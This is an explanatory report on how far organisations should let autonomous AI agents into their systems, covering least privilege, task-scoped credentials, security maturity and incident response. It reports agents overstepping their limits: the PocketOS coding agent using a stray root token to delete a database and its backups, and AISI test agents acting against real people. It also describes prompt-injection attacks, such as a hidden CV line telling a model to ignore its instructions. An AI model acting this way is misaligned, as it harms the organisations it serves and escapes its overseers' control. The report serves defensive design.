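# When organisations should give autonomous AI agents access to their systems

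## What an organisation grants when it gives an AI agent access

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. A person asks for a result, such as a filed expense claim or a repaired piece of code, and the agent works towards it by reading files, querying databases, sending messages and changing records. A chatbot only returns text and leaves the rest to its user. Organisations want agents for their ability to act in the organisation's systems, but the access an agent needs to do its work also lets it do that work badly or do something nobody asked for.

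The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user has set. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and added case studies and new recommendations in May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

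### From a request to an action

Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and agents built on them, divides an agent into four parts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, runs the loop and applies guardrails. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is where all this runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Most agents also need credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens that a company system uses to identify whoever is connecting to it.

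In an example from Anthropic, an employee back from a business trip asks Claude to submit the receipts. The harness passes the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model plans the steps (transcribe each photo, find the amount and vendor, pick a category, submit) and produces text that names a tool and the values to put into it. The harness turns that text into a call to the expense system and attaches a credential. The expense system checks the credential, accepts or refuses the claim, and returns a reply, which the harness passes to the model as more text. If a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, the submission fails, and Claude might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. The loop runs until the task is finished or the agent needs an answer from a person.

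The model never touches the expense system directly. Each of its actions passes through a tool, a credential and a receiving system, and the organisation can set limits at any of them. The organisation should not rely on the harness alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs from another company that sells agents, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Isolation has to come from the environment, for example a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes an agent can reach. If the organisation hires a vendor to run the agent, the vendor is responsible for the security of its service, but the organisation still chooses which data the agent may see and what it may do with them.

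### Access, authority and autonomy

Access is what an agent can technically reach or do with its tools, credentials and network connections. Authority is what the organisation has allowed it to do, which may be much less. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding each step.

The IMDA framework uses these words differently. It separates autonomy from "action-space", meaning the systems an agent can enter and whether it can only read there or also write. But it also calls action-space "authority", which blurs the difference between what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do. The same framework lists "unauthorised actions" among the risks, such as skipping an approval required by company policy, which can happen only when an agent is able to do more than it is permitted to do.

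An organisation can grant very wide access without listing what it includes. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would, can do almost anything its user could do on the same machine. The agent's autonomy can also vary. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: the person directs and approves every step; the two collaborate, with the person approving significant steps; the agent works and a person approves only critical actions; or the agent works and a person only observes, perhaps auditing afterwards. An organisation can choose among these however capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues mainly that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with capability. Anthropic's products offer this choice for single actions, so a user can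 let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

An agent that watches server logs unattended overnight, using a credential that can only read them, has a lot of autonomy and very little access. Another agent helps an engineer reorganise the company's user accounts. It has administrator rights, but the engineer approves each command. This agent has almost no autonomy, yet one careless approval could lock out the whole staff. Authority is separate from both autonomy and access. The second agent's administrator rights let it delete every account, but nobody has authorised it to delete any.

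Some evidence suggests that real deployments also vary in this way. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude score a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they are a model's estimates of isolated calls, privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and risk is only a rough stand-in for access. Still, the two pairs of scores are far enough apart that ranking agents on a single scale from "limited" to "powerful" would misplace at least one of these uses.

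### The invoice agent and the subscription

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access and authority with an invented example of a company processing approved invoices. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, and asks about anything unusual. A conventional program applies fixed matching rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, then chooses tools to complete the task. All three make the same payment when the invoice is ordinary.

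Then the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and takes it to someone who can approve it. The program stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing serves its goal and try to pay. The company's systems may not block the payment, since the credential is valid, the vendor may be approved and the amount may fall under the payment limit. But a renewal binds the company to a contract, and nobody gave the invoice agent the job of making contracts.

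Checking a credential establishes which identity is calling and which operations it can use, and in this case someone chose those operations in advance for paying invoices. A payment system that checks only the caller, the vendor and the amount cannot tell whether a particular payment is part of the task. This rarely causes problems with employees, because most people have a sense of where their job ends, or with conventional programs, because they only follow paths their developers wrote down. An agent works at a program's speed and has roughly an employee's latitude, but there is no assurance that it has an employee's judgement.

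The comparison slightly understates the risks of employees and rules, since employees also renew things they shouldn't and a careless rule can pay for an unused subscription for years. Still, an organisation can't work out what it has authorised an agent to do by reading the agent's list of permissions. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task, partly through credentials that cover only that task, and to put an approval gate before any new commitment, so that the agent can't proceed until a person or an independent check allows it.

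Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays a founder's account of an incident at his software company, PocketOS, on 24 April 2026. A coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, an area for testing code, when its credential failed to match. It searched unrelated files, found a token with root-level (practically unlimited) rights, and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The token was genuine, so the system carried out the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body. By the founder's account, the agent's access included a token that nobody had meant to give it, because the token was in a file it could open. An organisation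 that lists only the permissions it deliberately assigned will therefore understate what it has granted.

### How far the harm can go

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take there and the destinations it can reach. The blast radius is the harm the agent could still do despite all enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential result the agent can bring about before another independent decision is required.

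A control counts as enforced only if it still works when the model is wrong. Instructing the agent never to email customers does not shrink the blast radius, because the model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. An enforced control would be a mail server that rejects the agent's messages.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. The agent can read every case file its credential opens, including anything customers have disclosed about their health or debts, and its replies can reach people outside the organisation. The approval step limits only the replies. If drafting is the agent's only way to send anything out, the most it can do without approval is put a poor draft in the queue and read records it may not have needed.

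Suppose the company then adds a web-search tool so that the agent can look up product manuals. Replies still need approval, but nobody approves search queries, and a query can carry a customer's name and medical condition to an outside server. The maximum completed effect is now a disclosure that no one can take back, even though the tool changes nothing in the company's own records and most people would call it harmless.

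The blast radius depends heavily on how much the agent can read. A leak could expose every customer if the agent's credential opens the whole archive, but only one if it opens just the case in hand. Even without the search tool, a leak is possible because a hurried reviewer may approve a reply that quotes another customer's file. OpenAI advises limiting both the data an agent can read and the effects it can have outside. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer. That average is reassuring, but a particular company can't infer much from it about its own risk, because an average can hide a few dangerous deployments and a single irreversible action may do serious harm.

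### Least privilege and prompt injection

Under least privilege, a long-standing principle in security engineering, an actor gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. In most systems, that means refusing any access that nobody has expressly allowed.

Agents make the principle hard to apply because their tasks arrive in ordinary language after installation, whereas the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can fix its permissions before anyone installs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to go to issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, and post a comment saying the job is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser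 session. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. Nobody could have listed the right permissions beforehand, because they depend on the request.

It is easiest to grant an agent broad access once and never change it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Organisations may not notice that they have granted such broad access. Alger's (2026) *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* reports research by the security vendor Cequence and a partner in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

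Excess access matters more because agents can be made to follow instructions from people other than those who deployed them. In prompt injection, an attacker does this by placing text in material the agent reads. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a line in theirs telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the recruiter's instructions from the contents of the CV. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to favour genuine instructions or by labelling outside material, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. He advises designers to assume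 the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

On that assumption, an organisation that gives its agent access might also be giving that access to any stranger who can get the agent to read a document. The six agencies conclude that organisations should never grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic takes a different approach internally. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider twelve months earlier. The company reasons that failures have become less likely, though the possible damage grows with access, and that not using an agent that can do a team's work now means giving up a lot. It concludes that the sensible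 approach is to limit the possible damage and deploy the agents.

Anthropic sells agents and can call on the engineers who build them when something breaks. The agencies write with governments and critical infrastructure in mind. Most organisations fit neither description, and they have to decide for each agent how much access to give it, for which task, and under what conditions.

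## Constrained tools and access limited to one task

Few people object to least privilege as an aim, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The difficulty is turning the principle into particular tools and credentials. An organisation can build tools that do only a few things and issue credentials that last only as long as one task needs them.

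### What makes a tool constrained

A constrained tool exposes only a few defined operations, and something outside the model enforces its limits. Suppose an employee asks an agent to change one colleague's manager in the company's records. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that could do this. One updates the manager field through the personnel system's normal interface, which starts the usual workflow, notifies people and writes an audit log. Another runs a command directly on the employee database and bypasses validation. A third uses master credentials to change the field in every corporate directory at once. All of them complete the task, but only the first is constrained. If the model misreads the request, one call to that tool gives one person the wrong manager, and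 the log records the change.

Telling an agent to use only one of its tools does not constrain it, because the others would still work if the agent called them. A read-only role does stop the agent from changing customer records, but the agent can still read all of them and may send what it reads elsewhere through another tool. A constrained tool for the same job might return only one customer's delivery date.

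A sandbox does little to limit what an agent does through the connections the sandbox allows. If the agent can reach the payroll system from inside the sandbox, it can perform every payroll operation its credential permits.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, ran cyber security challenges on seven models. The 122 runs took place inside virtual machines that isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

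No agent broke out of the sandbox, as the open connection already led outside. AISI had granted the connection for one purpose, but the agents could use it for any other, so they could do more than they were authorised to do. The rate is weak evidence of how ordinary office agents would behave, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, one model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged the open connection an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It is now building finer network controls into these tests and will require staff to justify each grant of internet access. A tool that fetched only approved packages might have been enough for downloads, but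 it would have made the tests less like the conditions a real attacker works in.

### Where an organisation can narrow access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. A user connects a coding assistant with an older type of access token that covers every repository (project store) the user can open. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools that read, with access to that repository alone.

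The organisation can start by limiting which tools the agent sees. Hiding the other 38 or so stops the model from choosing them, but this limit is weak if the token still covers them and the agent can send requests another way, such as through a command line. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks. It also recommends plain, standardised tool descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

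Many systems check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and reuse the result. The agencies describe an attacker compromising the scheduling component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old "allow" decisions, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the system should decide whether to allow each tool call as it is made, taking into account who asked, for what task, and what content prompted the agent to act.

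A check on each call can also cover its arguments, the values the agent supplies. The same reading tool can accept one repository's name and reject all others. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to where the action takes effect, so that the payment system enforces the payment threshold. The personnel tool also needs such a limit, because without one an agent could change every employee's manager, one call at a time.

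The data a tool returns are easier to overlook. An agent asked about tomorrow's meetings only needs a tool that reads the calendar. A tool that searches the whole workspace could also answer the question, but it would open email and files too. Returned text can also contain an attacker's instructions, though a tool that returns only a date leaves very little room for them. Because of this risk, the agencies advise checking what tools return.

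An agent may also start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. Surapani and colleagues argue that each sub-agent should have less authority than its parent, so that one sent to read a single document cannot also send email merely because its parent can. The six agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating authority without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

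### From a task to a short-lived credential

A tool with limited functions may still use a credential that gives access to the whole system, and anyone who steals that credential can bypass the tool. OpenAI describes how an organisation can issue a narrower credential for each task, and the GitHub summary shows the steps.

When the user makes the request, the system creates a task and a token to represent it. The token ties the task to the person who asked and to the running copy of the agent, and it can also record the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges this token for a credential that covers one action on one resource, in this case reading the issues in a single repository. This exchange lets the organisation apply its policy before the agent touches anything. A credential manager keeps the credential out of the text the model sees, so an attacker cannot trick the model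 into repeating it. GitHub also checks the call when it arrives. If the user then asks the agent to fix the code, the agent needs a new credential that allows writing.

Parts of this exist already. A GitHub app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.

Access that expires automatically is more dependable than access someone must remember to withdraw. In an emergency, though, the organisation can't wait for it to expire. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token may stay valid in another service after the task ends, and revoking the credential does not halt work already under way. Revocation also takes time to spread, and until then services may accept cached tokens. Even a very short-lived token offers no protection against a disclosure, which can happen in seconds.

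The six agencies' procurement scenario shows how an attacker can exploit broad access that nobody reviews after granting it. To reduce friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity performed each action.

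The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. In it, the review at deployment had considered the agent and its job, but the danger came later through a minor component. If each credential had covered a single task, the attacker could have done only what the current task allowed, such as reading one supplier's quote, and only until the credential expired. The attacker could still have exploited the other agents' trust in the procurement agent, or a task that involved approving a payment.

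### How much access the task removes

Conventional systems assign permissions by role because setting them for each of an employee's tasks would take too long. An agent's tasks arrive as text, which another program can read to decide what access each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how much unneeded access such a program could remove.

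The test used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks to predict those permissions from the description, and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and an agent holding all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

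Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure, and adding the task-reading model raised the total to 84.4%. Both figures overstate the practical benefit because they assume every agent starts with access to everything, which few organisations allow. Measured against the department role, a more realistic baseline, the model removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

The exposure measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a filter that granted nothing would score 100%. With the model alone, 21% of the test tasks lacked a permission they required, and adding the role limits raised this to 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should wrongly refuse fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that were correct. No setting met both conditions.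 Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, reduced wrong refusals to 11%, but it gave 42% of tasks permissions they did not need, compared with 23% for RoBERTa at the setting Noyan used for the comparison.

Task limits outperformed role limits by enough that the advantage probably holds outside this invented company, though the exact percentages may not. The tests did not measure security under attack, because every task was legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that the model would grant too much access if an attacker tampered with the description it reads.

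Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess when Noyan weighted it by risk. A more capable model would not help much, because this single permission covers both harmless and sensitive lookups. Noyan proposes splitting it. A constrained tool that looks up one order would achieve something similar, since the agent would no longer need general permission to read the database.

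### Whether agents choose the narrower tool themselves

An organisation could skip some of this work if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that could finish the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could finish the task alone. Two AI models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The first call to a limited tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent turned to a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

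Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models did this much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single limited tool and in 35 after trying two.

General safety training didn't stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than they needed. After this training, one model refused 79.5% of harmful requests, up from none, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A second model's rate rose. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% of scenarios.

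In a follow-up in October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried something cheaper. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest fall from labels alone:

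| What the agent received | Turned to a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved how often the agent chose a powerful tool early on, but barely changed how often it ended up with one, because it tried the limited tools first. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent switched to a powerful tool after one error without labels and after three with them. With both measures, it retried the first tool, and this worked.

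Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned to a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed fewer than a fifth of the scenarios. It usually tried each limited tool once, got an error each time, then stopped and reported the failure. This counts as an incomplete task in the benchmark, though many organisations would prefer a reported failure to a forced change in their personnel database.

Newer models may well do better than these. The scenarios also differ from real work, where an agent sometimes needs a powerful tool because a limited one is inadequate. Still, an organisation that knows a limited tool is enough has little reason to also provide a powerful one. Labels and instructions are useful where the agent does need a choice, but five of the eight models safely completed fewer than a third of the scenarios even with the best combination of the two.

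### Two safe tools that leak together

Tools that seem safe individually can be dangerous in combination, so restricting each one separately may not be enough. For example, an agent that can read private code and post to a public page could disclose that code. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported attack of this kind on GitHub, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack requires untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out, all in the same session.

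Noyan tried three rules that banned certain combinations of permissions in advance. One took away an agent's ability to make web requests if it could also read uploaded files. The rules were never triggered while the model that reads the task was working. Without that model, they reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics.

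Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were blocked unnecessarily. The agents would never have used both permissions in a forbidden pair, and held both only because their department's role included them. A better rule would let the agent use either permission and then refuse the other. Noyan recommends this but has not tested it, and Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in the field.

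Such a rule also has to account for what the agent has already read, because withdrawing access to a private file does not remove its contents from the model's context. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would therefore keep a session marked as having held sensitive data until the organisation discards that context. The rule would also obstruct legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner granted an exception.

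### A read-only connector that learns to write

Suppose a company approves a connector that can only search support tickets, and the supplier later releases an update that lets it edit them too. If the company approved the connector only by name, the agent can gain the new action without anyone deciding to grant it. OpenAI advises keeping new actions blocked until the responsible owner has reviewed them. With a list of approved versions, the company would catch the change earlier.

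How much the update matters depends on the credential. If the credential permits only reading, the ticket system will reject edits even if the connector now offers them. If the credential always permitted writing and only the connector's design prevented it, the supplier has removed the company's only limit on edits. A company that calls a connector read-only ought to know whether the credential enforces that limit or only the connector's design does.

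### A task whose needs nobody can know in advance

An agent asked to fix a failing build may have to read the code before anyone can tell what it must change. A narrow credential can therefore leave it unable to finish the task, but a broad one exposes everything it might need. OpenAI's solution is to pause and ask for a new decision when the task goes beyond its original scope.

The elastic scheme from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would handle some of those decisions automatically. The agent holds a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. Borrowing uses points from a budget that refills slowly. Each minute of read access uses 1 point, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three dangerous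 elements is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests also increase the number of points deducted, and when the budget runs out the agent falls back to its baseline.

In a worked example, the agent borrows read access to diagnose the fault, adds write access for six minutes to repair it, and then returns both. This uses 93 points, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. The figures come from an illustrative simulation, and the scheme has not been tested as a whole. The labelling experiment gives some reason to doubt that agents will limit their access just because they can see how many points it uses. The budget and the refusals would still constrain agents that ignored this information, provided that every route to the organisation's systems passed through the scheme. A budget limits how much access an agent holds and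 for how long, but it can't make a single irreversible action safe, so such actions would still need their own approval.

### What narrow access costs

The most visible drawback of these limits is that they sometimes refuse access an agent needs. In Noyan's test, roughly a fifth of tasks lacked something they needed. Such tasks either fail or wait while someone decides whether to grant more access, and the wait can cancel out much of the agent's speed. OpenAI warns that obstructive controls can push staff towards less governed alternatives, which is plausible even though the company has an interest in customers using its agents freely. It suggests telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

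Someone also has to configure these restrictions. Noyan's system depended on a written company policy, a list of permissions and 500 labelled examples. Training the small model took about fourteen minutes, so computing was a small part of the effort. For the labelling experiment, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues needed labels for 3,264 tools. A model drafted them, and an independent rater who checked 150 agreed with 82% of the labels for type of access. In most of the disagreements, the rater judged the tool more powerful than its label indicated. An organisation labelling its own tools would face the same kind of disagreements, and would have to settle them again whenever a tool changed.

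These restrictions block more work in some fields than in others. Noyan's bans on combinations blocked nearly a third of the tasks in data and analytics, where staff routinely pull in information from outside, but none in finance, legal or customer service.

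## Security maturity as a condition of access

Security maturity is how reliably an organisation can identify, limit, observe, stop and recover from what happens in its systems. It matters when deciding whether to give an agent access because a mistake does much less harm if the organisation finds and reverses it within minutes than if a customer has to report it. Narrow tools and short-lived credentials reduce the harm an agent can do, but someone still has to notice when these limits fail, halt the agent and repair the damage.

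### What a mature organisation can do

An organisation needs to know which agents it has. OpenAI recommends an inventory of every pilot and working agent, recording its accountable owner, its business purpose, what it can reach and what it can do there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also recommend regularly comparing the inventory with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Without that refusal, being unregistered wouldn't stop an agent from working.

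Many large firms haven't got this far. The security vendor Cequence commissioned the survey whose respondents were very confident about least privilege. The research firm EMA ran it, questioning 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to TechInformed. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47% lacked a reliable inventory. Firms had also shelved or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, often without cleaning up afterwards, even though the agents had credentials and access to live systems.

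Each agent also needs an owner. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks the business leader who approved the use should answer for the outcome, and the security chief for the limits on the agent and how quickly someone can stop it. This seems right, since a security team can tell whether an agent issued a refund but usually not whether the customer deserved one.

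If an agent uses an employee's account, the log records its actions as the employee's. Most organisations cannot reliably tell the actions of agents from those of people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026). An agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person who gave it the task. A separate identity also lets the organisation withdraw one agent's access without affecting anyone else's. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, each session gets a token with reduced permissions, which an administrator can revoke without disabling the user's own credentials.

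After a mistake, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's minimum record covers who asked, which agent and task were involved, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the effect. Even where the law doesn't require logs, an investigator needs these details to distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed one. The agent must not be able to edit the record. In an example from the six agencies, a company gives a patching agent write access across its file system, and the agent follows a malicious insider's request to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs.

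Even a complete log may not make an attack obvious. Anthropic points out that when malicious text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator has to compare the call with the agent's task to see that something was wrong.

An organisation must also be able to stop a running agent and restore what it changed. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. This repairs the agent but doesn't bring back records it deleted, so the organisation also needs a history or backup that the agent can't reach. PocketOS lacked one, and its agent deleted the backups along with the database.

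It is hard to tell how many organisations could manage such a restoration. In a survey by Rubrik, which sells rollback products, every Australian respondent said they could not roll back an agent's actions without disrupting systems, according to Intelligent CIO APAC. Such unanimity is unusual and may mean only that any rollback causes some disruption, which is a much weaker finding than an inability to restore anything.

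### Certificates, policies and budgets

An organisation can have a certificate, a written policy and a large security budget and still lack all of these abilities. A certificate records that an assessor checked certain systems against certain requirements, perhaps before the organisation had any agents. Half the agents may have no owner even though the policy requires one, and the organisation may have bought monitoring software that nobody has connected to the agents.

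The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* reports that 92% of Australian government bodies achieved an overall rating of "Effective" under a compliance-based reporting model. In 2025, only 22% reached Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight, the directorate's set of technical protections, even after allowing for substitute controls. These results are compatible because the two assessments cover different things, but the compliance rating is little help in judging whether one of these bodies could contain a faulty agent.

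An organisation's maturity level can drop when the requirements get tougher, even if its security is no worse. The share reaching Level 2 fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, after the directorate toughened the requirements in November 2023.

A demonstration would be more informative than either score. A manager could pick a running agent at random and time how long staff take to name its owner, show what it did last Tuesday, stop it and reverse one of its changes. OpenAI recommends that organisations run response drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before they give agents broad autonomy.

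### Eighteen prerequisites from six agencies

The six agencies belong to countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Appendix A of their May 2026 guidance lists 18 cyber security prerequisites for organisations to consider before introducing agents. The first ten concern design and the other eight development. The appendix does not match the prerequisites to particular failures, but the risks and invented scenarios elsewhere in the guidance suggest most of the pairings below.

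| Prerequisite | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Strong authentication | An attacker impersonates an agent and uses its access |
| Transparency that makes signs of deception detectable | An agent misreports its actions or conceals a flaw it found |
| Established frameworks, such as zero trust (verifying every request, wherever it comes from) | One agent accepts another's requests without checking them |
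| A sandboxed environment with encryption, rate limits and cleaning of inputs | A compromised agent reaches its neighbours, or a runaway agent exhausts the system |
| Least privilege for each role | The patching agent can delete firewall logs |
| Permissions for exact resources, operations and times | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Credentials that expire when the job ends | A stolen key still works months later |
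| Extra privileges only for a sub-task, withdrawn at once afterwards | Temporary access gradually becomes permanent |
| Secure protocols and safe defaults | An outsider reads agents' messages, or an agent continues when it should stop |
| Checks that messages are unaltered and recent | An attacker changes a command or replays an old one |
| Secure development practices | A developer's configuration error opens a way in |
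| A small application with monitored components | A malicious component goes unnoticed |
| Only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts | A third-party scheduler arrives with access nobody reviewed |
| Frameworks for protecting software integrity | Someone tampers with code before it reaches the organisation |
| Supply-chain risk management | An agent loads a malicious tool with a familiar-looking name |
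| Existing governance policies | Several agents cause an error together and nobody is accountable |
| Threat modelling (working out beforehand how an attack could proceed) | Nobody spots a path from an untrusted document to a payment |
| Incident response plans and teams, tested regularly | Staff learn how to stop an agent during the emergency |

Most of the list is about preventing failures, and only the incident response entry deals directly with recovery. An organisation could satisfy all 18 entries without a complete inventory of its agents. The main text of the guidance fills some of these gaps with advice on keeping a registry, interrupting tasks and preventing agents from writing to logs. An organisation that uses only the appendix as its checklist would miss this advice.

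The appendix is also more useful to companies that build agents than to those that buy them. A buyer can't apply secure development practices to someone else's product, although it can ask the supplier for evidence of them. The appendix also doesn't set out how much of each item a given level of access requires. For example, checking messages between agents is essential when several agents approve payments together, but nearly irrelevant for a single agent that looks up product manuals.

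### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

An incident plan needs separate steps for stopping an agent and revoking its credentials, because the two usually take effect in different places. Stopping the agent ends a process on one machine. The credentials work in another system, such as a payment service, which may have no way to detect that the process has ended.

Suppose an agent wrongly sends 500 refunds to a payment queue before someone stops it. The payment service will keep processing the queue, and the agent's token will still work for any sub-agent that received it or attacker who copied it. If staff instead revoke the token but leave the agent running, it can't request more refunds, but it still has the customer data it has read and may be able to send that data out through another connection. Refunds that the service has already accepted may also go through.

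Staff therefore have to stop the agent and any sub-agents, prevent the credential system from issuing new tokens, cancel the existing tokens in every system that accepts them, and clear the queue. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, then checking that later work has stopped. This is much easier if the agent has its own identity. If it shares a credential with the payroll software, revoking that credential could also stop salary payments, so staff may hesitate.

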